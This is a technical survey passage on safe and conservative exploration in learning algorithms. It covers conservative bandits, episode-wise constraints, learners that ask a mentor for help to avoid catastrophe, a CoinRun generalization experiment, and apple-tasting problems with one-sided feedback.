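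Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms in simulations with a default worth 0.5, one option worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, averaging each result over about 4,000 runs. Over 10,000 rounds, Conservative UCB lost more as $\alpha$ approached zero. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, it eventually did nearly as well as unrestricted UCB. A version that also had to learn the default's value did only slightly worse. Another algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had less regret than Conservative UCB because it explored early, but it broke the rule in the early rounds, which Zonlex could not have survived.

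### Loose estimates make the learner too careful

Conservative UCB can be much slower in practice than in the table. The table uses narrow confidence bounds that hold for one estimate at a time, but the guarantee requires bounds that hold in all rounds at once. Wu and colleagues' simplest formula also allows for noisier rewards than plain successes and failures. With one alternative and a 10% chance of error, it gives a margin of 1.36 after ten tries, which is wider than the range of possible rewards. The learner would count the alternative as worthless until the 88th try, and would need about 1,400 default rounds instead of 54. The researchers also give a tighter formula and recommend it for practical use.

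Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that most of the extra regret in their simulation came from the learner underestimating how well it had already done. A version of the algorithm that knew its exact budget had almost the same regret as unrestricted UCB, so the rule itself, which was 5% in their case rather than 10%, added little.

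The new algorithm changes Conservative UCB in two ways. The first change replaces the worst-case value of each past choice with the rewards the learner received, minus a single margin for luck. In a problem with ten options and a million rounds, this reduced regret by 43%. The second change applies when the most promising option fails the budget check. The learner then takes the most promising option that passes, and uses the default only if none does. This change alone reduced regret by 12%, and the two together reduced it by more than 51%. These figures come from the problem, out of 70, where the new algorithm had the smallest advantage. The worst-case guarantee hardly improved. In the simple bandit problem it had little room to improve, because Conservative UCB was already close to the lower bound.

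Garcelon and colleagues also relaxed the rule itself, since a manager may look at the results every few days rather than after every click. The learner can fall below the required total if the default would make up the shortfall before the next check. With checks every 100 rounds and $\alpha=0.1$, the learner in the two-option example could start with ten tries in a row. Even if all ten earned nothing, 90 default rounds would earn 45, exactly the amount required. With more time between checks, the learner loses less reward by following the rule.

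### Contextual problems

The best option often depends on the situation. For example, the best advertisement to show may depend on the visitor. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the budget to problems where each option has a list of features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. The learner doesn't know the weights, so it keeps a set of plausible ones. It finds the option that could have the highest average reward under any weights in the set, and chooses it only if doing so would stay within the budget even under the least favourable ones.

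Each try now also gives information about other options with the same features. Kazerouni and colleagues proved that the learner falls back on the default only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so the added loss does not grow with time. In simulations with 100 options over 40,000 rounds, where the default was the tenth-best option, their algorithm never broke the rule. The unrestricted version often broke it during the first 1,000 rounds, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

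The researchers point out that a long record of the default can pin down the default's own reward without revealing all the weights. If every advertisement in the record has a picture, the record cannot show how an advertisement without one would do. Default rounds build up the allowance for experiments, but the system still has to run those experiments.

### When a try changes the situation

The budget argument assumes that the default adds the same amount whenever the learner returns to it. This is true of bandit problems by definition, but in reinforcement learning more generally, actions also change the learner's situation. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an action can look safe for one step and still lead to a state from which even the default policy performs badly.

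Suppose the default earns nothing for 20 rounds after one try of the unfamiliar option. The learner could then fall short by the required 0.45 in each of 21 rounds, or 9.45 in total. It would need 189 default rounds to save that much, instead of nine. It would also need advance information that the recovery takes no more than 20 rounds.

Their algorithm handles this by planning whole policies and subtracting an allowance for the time a policy takes to settle. To prove that it works, the researchers assume that the learner gets from any state to any other in a bounded average time, whatever policy it follows. The guarantee depends on the longest such time, and the number of steps spent on the default may grow with the square root of the total number of steps instead of staying bounded. They left open whether conservative learners need this assumption.

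The algorithm was tested on a stock-keeping problem in which a manager orders goods each month for a store that holds up to six items. The default policy earned 0.565 a month on average, and the best possible policy earned 0.603. Over 70,000 months, the algorithm first followed the default, then mixed in other policies, and finally behaved much like an unrestricted learner. It never broke the rule, while the unrestricted learner broke it in a significant share of the first 15,000 months. However, no order in this problem could close the store for good.

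### A limit on the total or on every attempt

A running total lets the learner make up for one very bad round with many good ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, argue that this protection is wrong for a robot learning to walk, which should not damage itself on any attempt. They require every episode (one attempt from start to finish) to have an expected reward above a threshold, regardless of how well earlier episodes went.

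Their solution is to mix policies. One of their algorithms, EpsMix, randomly chooses between the default policy and a more exploratory one at the start of each episode. In the two-option example with a threshold of 0.45, a learner that assumes the unfamiliar option is worthless can choose it with a probability of 10%, since $0.9\times 0.5=0.45$. It tries the option about once in ten rounds, as often as a learner that builds up its allowance for nine rounds, but it can start in the first round.

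Choosing at random between the default and adventurous policies for each episode meets the threshold only on average. In an episode that uses the adventurous policy, the expected reward may be far below the threshold, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their other algorithm, StepMix, makes smaller changes. It follows the default policy for the first part of an episode, then switches to the adventurous one, switching earlier as its estimates improve. When it needs a policy between two adjacent switching points, it randomizes at a single step.

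In small simulated problems, both algorithms reached the best policy without breaking the rule. Li and colleagues also proved that the stricter rule adds only a term that hardly grows with the number of episodes. They say this term matches, up to a constant, the lower bound that other researchers had proved for running totals, but the match is loose when the allowance is small. If the default falls short of the best policy by $\Delta_0$ and the learner may lose $\kappa$ per episode, the leading parts of the term and the bound differ by a factor of $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$. With $\Delta_0=0.1$, the factor is 3 when $\kappa$ is 0.05 and 11 when $\kappa$ is 0.01.

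*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires every action, in each round, to have an expected reward of at least $1-\alpha$ times the default's. Such a rule makes the original error permanent if the options are unrelated and the learner cannot treat a random draw between them as one action. After four successes in ten tries, the unfamiliar option has a lower bound of 0.01, far below the required 0.45. In problems with shared features, a learner may still avoid this by choosing actions that differ only slightly from the default.

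### An allowance that hardly grows

A 10% allowance is a small share, but its total grows with the number of rounds. In the two-option example, it comes to 50 after 1,000 rounds and 50 million after a billion. Several papers from October 2026 examine how far designers can tighten it.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) allows a learner's expected total loss compared with the default to grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds. The paper proves that this allowance is too small if the default never tries the unfamiliar option. Let $B$ be the learner's largest expected loss compared with a default worth 0.5 when the other option is worse. If $B$ is below about $\sqrt{T}/30$ over $T$ rounds, there is a case where the other option is better and the learner's regret is at least $T/(330B)$. With a billion rounds and $B=20$, that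 is about 150,000, whereas an ordinary learner's regret would be on the order of 32,000, the square root of a billion.

The reason is much the same as for the earlier lower bound. An allowance of $B$ permits only $B/\varepsilon$ tries of an option that is worse by $\varepsilon$, but the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tries to find out whether the option is worse or better by that amount. It therefore misses improvements smaller than roughly $1/B$. If the allowance is instead a fixed share of the reward collected, the size of the improvements the learner misses shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer.

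Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the default itself does some exploring. Their algorithm, DUET, is for choices made up of parts, such as the roads in a route, where the learner sees how well each part it uses performs. The default must use every part with at least some small probability. If it alternates between a route with roads 1 and 2 and another with roads 2 and 3, the learner can work out how well a route combining roads 1 and 3 would perform, even if no one has driven it. Random checks of declined cases would provide similar information for a system that refuses requests.

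DUET starts by choosing between the default and a learning algorithm with equal probability. It estimates how far each trails the best fixed choice in hindsight (its regret). If the learning algorithm trails by more than its budget, DUET doubles the budget and restarts with less weight on the learning algorithm. If the default trails by more than four times the budget, DUET doubles the learning algorithm's weight, because the estimated gain so far is enough to offset the greater risk. The expected loss compared with the default then grows only logarithmically, and the learner still finds the best choice. Both guarantees are averages over possible runs, so an unlucky run can lose more. The regret bounds also get worse as the default explores less.

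*SHPRR* (2026) sets a fixed cap on actual losses, including those due to bad luck. The learner cannot rebuild its budget by returning to the default, because the default is not an option it can choose. In the two-option example, each failure of the unfamiliar option uses up 0.5 of the budget and each success gives back 0.5. With a cap of 2, the learner must stop trying that option once failures outnumber successes by four, because another failure would break the cap. Even if the true success rate is 0.6, the chance that this ever happens is $(0.4/0.6)^4$, or about 20%. With a cap of 5, it is under 2%. A strict cap on actual losses therefore brings back the hot stove effect, though a moderate one makes it rare.

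Allowances that grow with earnings continue to do well in simulations. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies learners that show a user two items and see only which one the user prefers. One conservative algorithm never fell below 99.1% of the default's running total. Its regret was 1.39 times that of its unrestricted counterpart, while always choosing the default led to 3.5 times the conservative algorithm's regret. A second algorithm had 2.69 times the unrestricted regret. The rule is unusually easy to satisfy in this setting because only the better of the two items counts, so a learner that shows the default next to an unfamiliar item can never fall behind the default.

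### When later gains cannot make up for a loss

All these budgets treat losses and gains as interchangeable. This is reasonable for a company's revenue but much less so for a hospital, since a patient harmed by an experimental treatment gets nothing back when later patients do better. A rule that keeps total benefit at 90% of the default's would permit a policy under which one patient in ten gets no benefit. Limits on each episode help only if they still hold after the treatment is randomly chosen, because the patient lives with the treatment actually given.

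Like Sentenac and colleagues' method, the budget offers no protection if one try can end all future rewards. Suppose every try of the unfamiliar option carries a 0.3% risk of such an accident, as in the last section. Under the table's assumptions, Conservative UCB with $\alpha=0.1$ would play the default in 54 of the first 1,000 rounds and the unfamiliar option in the rest, unless an accident stopped it first. The chance of an accident within those rounds is about 94%. Every budget check before the accident would have passed, and the good results would have made each one easier to pass than the last.

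Suppose instead that the learner counted all the future earnings it could lose in an accident. To be sure of 90% of the default's earnings over 1,000 rounds, it would need to have earned 450 before taking the risk. At 0.5 a round, that takes 900 default rounds, so it could try the option only in the last 100 rounds, with little time left to use what it learned. With $\alpha=0.01$ it would have to wait 990 rounds, and with no fixed end it could never try the option. Conservative UCB doesn't make this calculation because it assumes that the default will always be available, so it would count the fatal try as a loss of at most 0.45.

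## The view that the learner should ask instead of trying

A budget for losses doesn't protect a learner that can't recover from a single bad mistake, so the learner needs to find out which actions are safe without trying them. People often do this by asking someone who knows. On this view, a learner with a mentor can avoid dangerous experiments and still correct its false beliefs, because the mentor's answers provide the evidence the learner would otherwise have to get by experimenting.

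Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved the main theorems behind this view in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their learner faces a new situation each round and either acts or asks a mentor for help. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does that. The learner never sees how safe any action was. The researchers point out that in reality we see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

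### Why the risks multiply

Plaut and colleagues count any irreparable harm as a catastrophe, including a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. Let $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ be the chance that action $y_t$ in situation $x_t$ avoids catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before. The learner's chance of getting through all $T$ rounds is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t).$$

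A learner that is safe with probability 0.999 in every round has a nearly perfect average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance, it would need to be safe with probability 0.99999 in each round.

The usual standard for a good learner, an average loss that shrinks towards zero, is too weak here. Over 10,000 rounds, a learner whose regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds could have a 1% chance of catastrophe in each round, compared with none for a perfectly safe mentor. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout would be $0.99^{10000}$, which is practically zero. Plaut and colleagues therefore define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run minus the learner's, and want this difference to approach zero as runs get longer. They also want the share of rounds in which the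 learner asks for help to approach zero, so that it needs less supervision over time.

### Why occasional questions are not enough in general

The learner can use an answer again only if advice carries over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization:

$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\le L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Here $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $L$ sets how quickly advice loses value as situations get further from the one it was given for. For example, a doctor's response to a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably about as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

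Even with this assumption, they proved that a learner that asks in a shrinking share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose situations are numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. The range is split into 10,000 equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two actions is correct there. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and riskiest in the middle, where it has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

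The learner gets no answers in at least 9,000 of these sections, so it has to guess there and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake is very unlikely to matter, but the learner's chance of getting through them all is only about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knows the correct actions is certain to get through.

The construction depends on the number of sections. With a million sections, even a learner that was wrong in every round would have at least a 60% chance of survival, because local generalization would make each mistake do so little harm. The proof uses far more sections than questions, but far fewer sections than rounds.

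### When the learner can stop asking

The mentor in that example follows no pattern, but real mentors often follow rules. Suppose a doctor treats every patient whose test result is above some cutoff between 0 and 1. If the learner asks about 1,000 randomly chosen results, the closest ones on either side of the cutoff will be about 0.002 apart on average. The learner then knows what the doctor would do about any result outside that gap.

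Plaut and colleagues proved that regret and the rate of asking both fall to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known and simple enough set of policies. One measure of a set's complexity is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set contains a policy matching every possible way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. It is 1 for cutoff rules, because no cutoff rule treats the patient with the lower of two results but not the one with the higher. In the 10,000-section example, the VC dimension is 10,000, and it grows without limit as the example is extended to longer runs.

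A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are not too concentrated in a small part of the range. If an adversary can choose each situation freely, the theorem requires the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, to be finite. These conditions are also standard for learning problems in which catastrophes cannot happen, so a mentor and local generalization together compensate for the added danger of catastrophe.

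The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. In a small random share of rounds, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer. In the other rounds, it checks whether the situation is familiar by searching the mentor's earlier answers for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If that situation is more than a set distance $r$ from the current one, it asks the mentor, and otherwise it takes the action.

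The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the familiarity test limits the cost of each. If the mentor chose the same action at a distance of at most $r$, local generalization means that the action adds a risk of at most $Lr$. The total added risk is therefore at most

$$\text{number of mistakes}\times L\times r.$$

Reducing $r$ lowers the risk but requires more questions, on the order of $1/r^n$ if $n$ numbers describe a situation. Risk only accumulates during a run, but the total can be lower for a longer run because the learner chooses $r$ according to the run's length.

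The default has to pass the same test as every other action. In the two-option example, every round presents the same situation. Suppose the mentor always takes the unfamiliar option. The learner has no answers in the first round, so it asks and sees the mentor take that option. If it later leans towards the default, it finds no record of the mentor choosing the default and asks again, so it never takes the default on its own. The learners in earlier sections got stuck because they could always fall back on the default. This learner eventually makes the better choice, although it never finds out that the unfamiliar option succeeds 60% of the time.

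### Seeking reward as well as safety

A learner that only avoids catastrophe may achieve little else. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that also seek reward, in settings where actions can change the situation permanently and nobody resets the learner. In one example, the learner has two untried actions, one leading to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. Without help or further assumptions, it can only guess which action is better.

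Regret here compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would earn in a separate run from the same start. If the learner falls into the trap and the mentor would not have, the learner's regret is nearly as large as the number of rounds. Cohen, Catt and Hutter studied a more lenient standard, under which the same learner would count as optimal once it was in the trap.

The proof has three steps, which the researchers call reductions. Each turns a method for one problem into a method for a harder one.

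The first reduction starts with an ordinary algorithm that is given the correct answer after every round. It turns this into a learner that asks for the answer in a random share of rounds and trains the algorithm only on those. If the original algorithm makes at most five mistakes however long it runs, a learner that asks in 10% of rounds makes at most 50 on average. The second reduction adds the familiarity test, which limits the harm from each remaining mistake enough to avoid catastrophe.

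The third leaves the algorithm unchanged. Because the learner never sees payoffs, it behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe, so the safety guarantee covers every definition that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use a definition that accounts for the chance of ending up in worse situations than the mentor would. If the guarantee limits the total added risk to $R$, and no reward exceeds 1, the learner earns at most $(T+1)R$ less than the mentor over $T$ rounds. With $R=0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, this is about 100, or 0.01 a round.

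The average loss and the rate of asking both have upper bounds that shrink roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the length of the run and $n$ is how many numbers describe each situation. Halving these bounds takes a run about 16 times as long when $n$ is 1, and about 4 million times as long when $n$ is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their learner begins with no knowledge of its surroundings, and they suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

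### A mentor with the same misconception

These theorems guarantee that the learner does nearly as well as its mentor, which is not always good enough. If the mentor in the two-option example always takes the default, the learner copies this and loses 0.1 in every round, but its regret is zero by the theorems' definition. A learner that matches a mentor who is safe with probability 0.999 in each round has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely. Plaut and colleagues think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application where no such mentor exists.

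A mentor may well share the learner's mistake, because mentors also learn from experience. In the earlier calculation, about 41% of learners who had to try the 0.6 option ten times eventually abandoned it, so a mentor drawn at random from that group would have the same chance of giving the wrong advice. Three mentors with independent experience would all be wrong about 7% of the time, but three who had copied one another might be no better than one. The theorems assume a single mentor with a fixed policy, so they don't cover disagreements between mentors or a mentor who changes their mind.

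Some learners can do better than their mentor. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy, in which the learner eventually does as well as the best policy if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. A mentor who took the default 95% of the time and the unfamiliar option 5% of the time could meet this condition. Kosoy's result requires a finite number of situations and hypotheses about the world. Like Cohen and Hutter's result, it does not guarantee improvement if the mentor never takes the better option.

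### A learner that does not know it is wrong

A learner that is certain of a false belief has no reason to ask about it. The random questions address this problem because they don't depend on the learner's confidence. Suppose the learner has no familiarity test and is certain that the default is better, but the mentor knows that the other option is better. The learner loses 0.1 each round by choosing the default. If it asks in a random 1% of rounds, it waits about 100 rounds for its first correction and loses about 10 in that time. If it asked only when unsure, it would never ask and would keep losing 0.1 every round.

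The theorems hold only if the learner measures the distance between situations perfectly. If it takes a new situation for a familiar one, it acts without asking, and the limit of $Lr$ on the loss from a mistake no longer applies. Plaut and colleagues compare this assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

The measure of distance also has to reflect the differences that matter. If the risk of cancer rose sharply for spots larger than 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would wrongly treat 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar. The learner doesn't need to know how to describe situations properly, but it needs correct distances from some description that satisfies local generalization. Without that assumption, a single mistake could be fatal, and Plaut and colleagues proved that catastrophe is unavoidable in some cases even when the mentor's policy is simple.

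A video game experiment shows how hard it can be to recognize an unfamiliar situation. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, where it must jump over walls and gaps to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and by the end of training the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. It still jumped over gaps and avoided enemies, so its play didn't suggest confusion.

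The researchers then let the agent ask for help, after which an expert played the rest of the level. They compared several rules for deciding when to ask. Some sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. The two best rules were simple. Under one, the agent asked when it gave even its preferred action a low probability, and under the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step.

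Plaut suggests that a small coin in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually have to find. The fixed-probability rule did well because an agent that has missed the coin spends longer in the level, which makes it more likely to ask. This works only because reaching the wall in CoinRun does no harm. If it killed the agent, help would often come too late. Even the best rules had only moderate success.

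### When help is slow or unavailable

In the theorems, the mentor answers immediately and the learner faces no penalty for asking. The share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero, but the total number of questions can keep growing. If one number describes each situation, a run 16 times as long may need about eight times as many questions. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), an earlier study of CoinRun, also leaves a penalty for asking out of the agent's reward, because the burden of providing help and the severity of harm vary so much between applications. It reports how well the agent does at different rates of asking.

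Plaut accepts that one person can supervise only so many agents and may answer too slowly. Until help arrives, the agent should do something safe, such as nothing. If help never comes, the original problem returns. Plaut argues that nobody should deploy agents in high-stakes settings without any supervision, but expects that commercial pressure may lead companies to do so anyway.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, therefore studied a learner with no mentor. It has a policy that works well in situations like those it trained on. Each round, it either follows the policy or abstains, which earns 0 and reveals nothing about what the policy would have earned. The policy's reward is never above 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. However, the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between situations, so the policy cannot be disastrous in a situation very close to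 one where it works well.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm divides a trusted region around the familiar situations into small cells. Inside the region, the learner follows its policy in each cell until the results show that this does harm. Outside the region, it always abstains. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, or about 13.8 for a million rounds. If $L$ is 1, a try at that distance has an expected loss of at most about 13.8. They proved that the average regret shrinks to zero if situations come independently from a fixed distribution.

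Inside the trusted region, the learner treats a lack of evidence as a reason to act, so a false belief that the policy is harmful cannot last merely because it goes untested. Outside the region, such a belief lasts for the whole run. Suppose one situation in ten is more than 10 units away, one in 100 is more than 100 units away, and so on in proportion. The learner would then abstain in about 7% of a million rounds, even if the policy would have earned 1 in each. Halving that share would take a trillion rounds. Liaw and Plaut note that good results could justify enlarging the trusted region, but their algorithm does not use them that way.

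They also proved that some of this caution is unavoidable. If extremely distant situations are common enough, a learner that acts in the first round without checking the distance can have an infinite expected loss. If every situation is far away, no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret shrinks to zero. The model does not include irreversible mistakes, because a long enough run makes up for any single loss. A learner that could be destroyed by a mistake would need a different guarantee.

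### Learning from people who accept the risk

A mentor may share the learner's false belief, but results from people who have tried the option can show that the belief is wrong. *Tiered Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) divides users into two groups by how much risk they accept. For example, some patients volunteer for a new treatment, while others prefer one that doctors have tested thoroughly. An ordinary exploring algorithm, such as an optimistic one, chooses for the group that accepts more risk. A pessimistic algorithm chooses for the more cautious group, using only data from the other group.

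In the two-option example, the explorers try the unfamiliar option while the cautious users stay with the default. At the confidence level used earlier, $\eta=1.5$, the pessimist switches after about 150 results averaging 0.6. With one user from each group per round, the cautious users lose about 15 in total before the switch and nothing after it. The guarantee requires wider margins that grow slowly with the number of rounds. With those margins, the pessimist switches after about 4,200 rounds, and the cautious users lose about 420.

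Huang and colleagues proved that the cautious group's expected regret stays below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds are run. If one good learning algorithm treated everyone alike, its regret would grow at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. The explorers' regret stays close to what a good ordinary algorithm would achieve, so protecting the cautious group adds almost nothing to it.

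The proof relies on the explorers doing well. An algorithm with low regret must choose the best option most of the time, so results for that option accumulate until the pessimist prefers it too, as in Banihashem and colleagues' line of customers. Misleading results can still cause mistakes, but the probability of a mistake falls fast enough that the total expected loss is finite.

This result requires a fixed gap between the best option and the others. In the bandit problem, the limit on regret is roughly inversely proportional to the gap, so reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the limit about ten times as large. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, separating the groups has no advantage in the worst case, because for any sufficiently long run there is a problem in which the cautious group's regret grows as fast as an ordinary learner's.

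The two groups must also respond to each option in the same way. Volunteers for a new treatment may be healthier than the patients who decline it. If it succeeds for 60% of the volunteers but only 40% of the cautious patients, more data from the volunteers will make the pessimist more confident in a figure that is wrong for the cautious patients. Its margin accounts for the number of results but not who produced them. Huang and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Their model also treats each attempt as a fresh start, so it leaves out harm that carries over to later attempts. They suggest that payment or free service could compensate the explorers for the risk, but neither could compensate a volunteer who died from the treatment.

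## Whether a refusal teaches the system anything

A learner with no mentor and no group of willing explorers can learn only from its own results, so how much it can learn depends on whether it gets any result when it declines. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, studied a learner that gets no result when it declines. The learner examines a series of apples and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it.

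In many decisions, a refusal gives little or no evidence of whether it was right. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, which gets feedback on the messages it lets through but often not on those it blocks, because users don't check them. A judge who refuses bail never finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released.

### Mistakes the learner cannot count

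In round $t$ the learner sees a case and makes a decision $\hat y_t$, which is 1 if it accepts the case and 0 if it rejects it. The true label $y_t$ is 1 if the case is acceptable and 0 if not. With one-sided feedback, the learner sees $y_t$ only when $\hat y_t=1$. Its mistakes fall into two groups:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\hat y_t\neq y_t]=\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\hat y_t=1,\,y_t=0]}_{\text{wrong acceptances, all visible}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1[\hat y_t=0,\,y_t=1]}_{\text{wrong rejections, all hidden}}.$$

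A learner that rejects all of 10,000 cases makes no mistakes if every case is bad and 10,000 if every case is good. Its record looks the same either way, so it can't use that record to narrow down how many mistakes it made. A learner that accepts every case sees all its mistakes. Since the only visible mistakes are wrong acceptances, a learner that adjusts only to the mistakes it sees will tend to become stricter.

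*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes missing labels that exist but are hidden from those that come into existence only through acceptance. A blocked message is already spam or not, and someone can open it to check. An applicant who is refused a loan has no repayment record, so the lender would have to make the loan to find out whether the applicant repays it.

### Which rules the learner can still learn

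A learner can sometimes work out the label of a rejected case from the cases it accepts. Suppose it has 50 candidate rules and knows that one of them labels every case correctly. But a pessimistic learner accepts a case only if all 50 rules would accept it. Every case it accepts turns out to be good, as every rule predicted, so it has a perfect visible record but never eliminates a rule.

An optimistic learner accepts a case if any remaining rule allows it. It never wrongly rejects a case, and each bad case it accepts eliminates at least one rule, so it makes at most 49 mistakes however long it runs.

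This approach can fail when there is no limit on the number of rules. Suppose a spam filter is given the fact that exactly one sender is legitimate, but not which one. If it received every label, it could reject everything until a label showed that it had rejected a legitimate message, and would make only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it might block the legitimate sender forever. A filter that accepted the first message from each sender could let in unwanted mail every round.

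Raman and colleagues describe a compromise based on counting. With 10,000 messages to come, the filter rejects a sender's first 100 messages and accepts the next one as a test. It wrongly rejects at most 100 messages before it finds the legitimate sender, and it wrongly accepts at most 100 because each test follows 100 rejections. In general, the method makes at most $1+2\sqrt{T}$ mistakes over $T$ rounds. Raman and colleagues prove that every learner makes at least $\sqrt{T}/8$ mistakes in the worst case, or about 12 for 10,000 messages.

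If exactly one sender were unwanted instead, the filter could accept everything until that sender appeared and would make at most one mistake. The two problems have the same Littlestone dimension, which is the most mistakes an ideal learner would make if it saw every label. One-sided feedback makes the first problem much harder because acceptable cases are rare.

Raman and colleagues therefore introduced another measure, the effective width, which is defined using a learner that sees every label. It is one more than the smallest number of wrong rejections that such a learner can guarantee not to exceed while also keeping its wrong acceptances below some fixed number. If one of the candidate rules is correct, only three rates are possible.

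| Effective width | Worst-case mistakes over $T$ rounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below a fixed limit | Exactly one sender is unwanted |
| 2 or more, but finite | In proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ | Exactly one sender is legitimate |
| Infinite | In proportion to $T$ | An unknown cutoff on a continuous score |

The cutoff is so hard because an adversary can keep presenting scores between the highest one known to be bad and the lowest one known to be good. The fixed limit in the first row can be very large. If only one of a million possible senders is legitimate, the effective width is 1, but the optimistic filter might make nearly a million mistakes. Over 10,000 messages, counting works far better.

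If labels are noisy, no rule is perfect, so researchers count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best rule in the set. Raman and colleagues proved that a learner can limit these extra mistakes to $3\sqrt{LT\ln T}$ over $T$ rounds, where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension. Even a learner that sees every label may make extra mistakes in proportion to $\sqrt{LT}$, so one-sided feedback adds relatively few when labels are noisy.

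Most of the earlier algorithms made some of their choices at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proved that randomness isn't necessary when one of the candidate rules is correct. In that case, a learner that follows a fixed procedure can learn any learnable set of rules with at most on the order of $\sqrt{LT\log T}$ mistakes.

### Choosing which case to try next

Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, studied learners that see all the cases at the start and choose the order in which to judge them, much as an employer with a pile of applications can decide whom to interview first. If cases are good above an unknown cutoff score and bad below it, the learner can accept cases from the highest score down until one turns out to be bad, then reject the rest. It makes at most one mistake.

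There are now four possible rates when one of the rules is correct: a fixed limit, growth that is at most logarithmic, growth at about $\sqrt{n}$, and growth in proportion to $n$. The learner can avoid growth in proportion to $n$ whenever the VC dimension is finite, which is a weaker requirement than a finite Littlestone dimension.

Devale and colleagues' general algorithm, Prune-and-Eat, repeats two steps. With 10,000 cases and a VC dimension of 1, it first sets aside every rule that would accept no more than about 300 of the remaining cases. If one of those rules is correct, rejecting every remaining case would cause at most about 300 mistakes. It then accepts the case that the largest number of remaining rules would accept. At least 3% of those rules must accept it, so if the case is bad, the algorithm eliminates at least 3% of them. Once no rules remain, it rejects all remaining cases.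 It makes at most about 610 mistakes in total, and up to about 300 of these may be wrong rejections that it never discovers.

Choosing the order helps the filter little when at most one sender is legitimate, because testing one sender reveals almost nothing about the others. Suppose 100 senders have each sent 100 messages. If the filter tests one message from each sender, it may wrongly accept 100 messages. If it blocks everyone, it may wrongly reject all 100 messages from a legitimate sender.

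### Accepting a random share of rejected cases

Helmbold and colleagues published a general remedy in a later version of their work in 2000. The method follows the decisions of an algorithm designed for full feedback, except that when the algorithm would reject a case, the method accepts it with a small probability $p$.

Suppose that with full feedback the algorithm makes at most $M_+$ wrong acceptances and $M_-$ wrong rejections. The random acceptances add at most $pT$ mistakes on average. Each wrong rejection has a chance $p$ of coming to light, so on average about $1/p$ of them occur for every one the learner discovers. After $M_-$ discoveries, the algorithm makes no more. The expected total is therefore at most

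$$M_+ + pT+\frac{M_-}{p},$$

which is smallest when $p=\sqrt{M_-/T}$ and then equals $M_+ +2\sqrt{TM_-}$. For the filter with one legitimate sender and 10,000 messages, $M_+$ is 0 and $M_-$ is 1. It should accept 1% of the messages it would otherwise block, and it will make at most 200 mistakes on average. Without these checks it could make 10,000.

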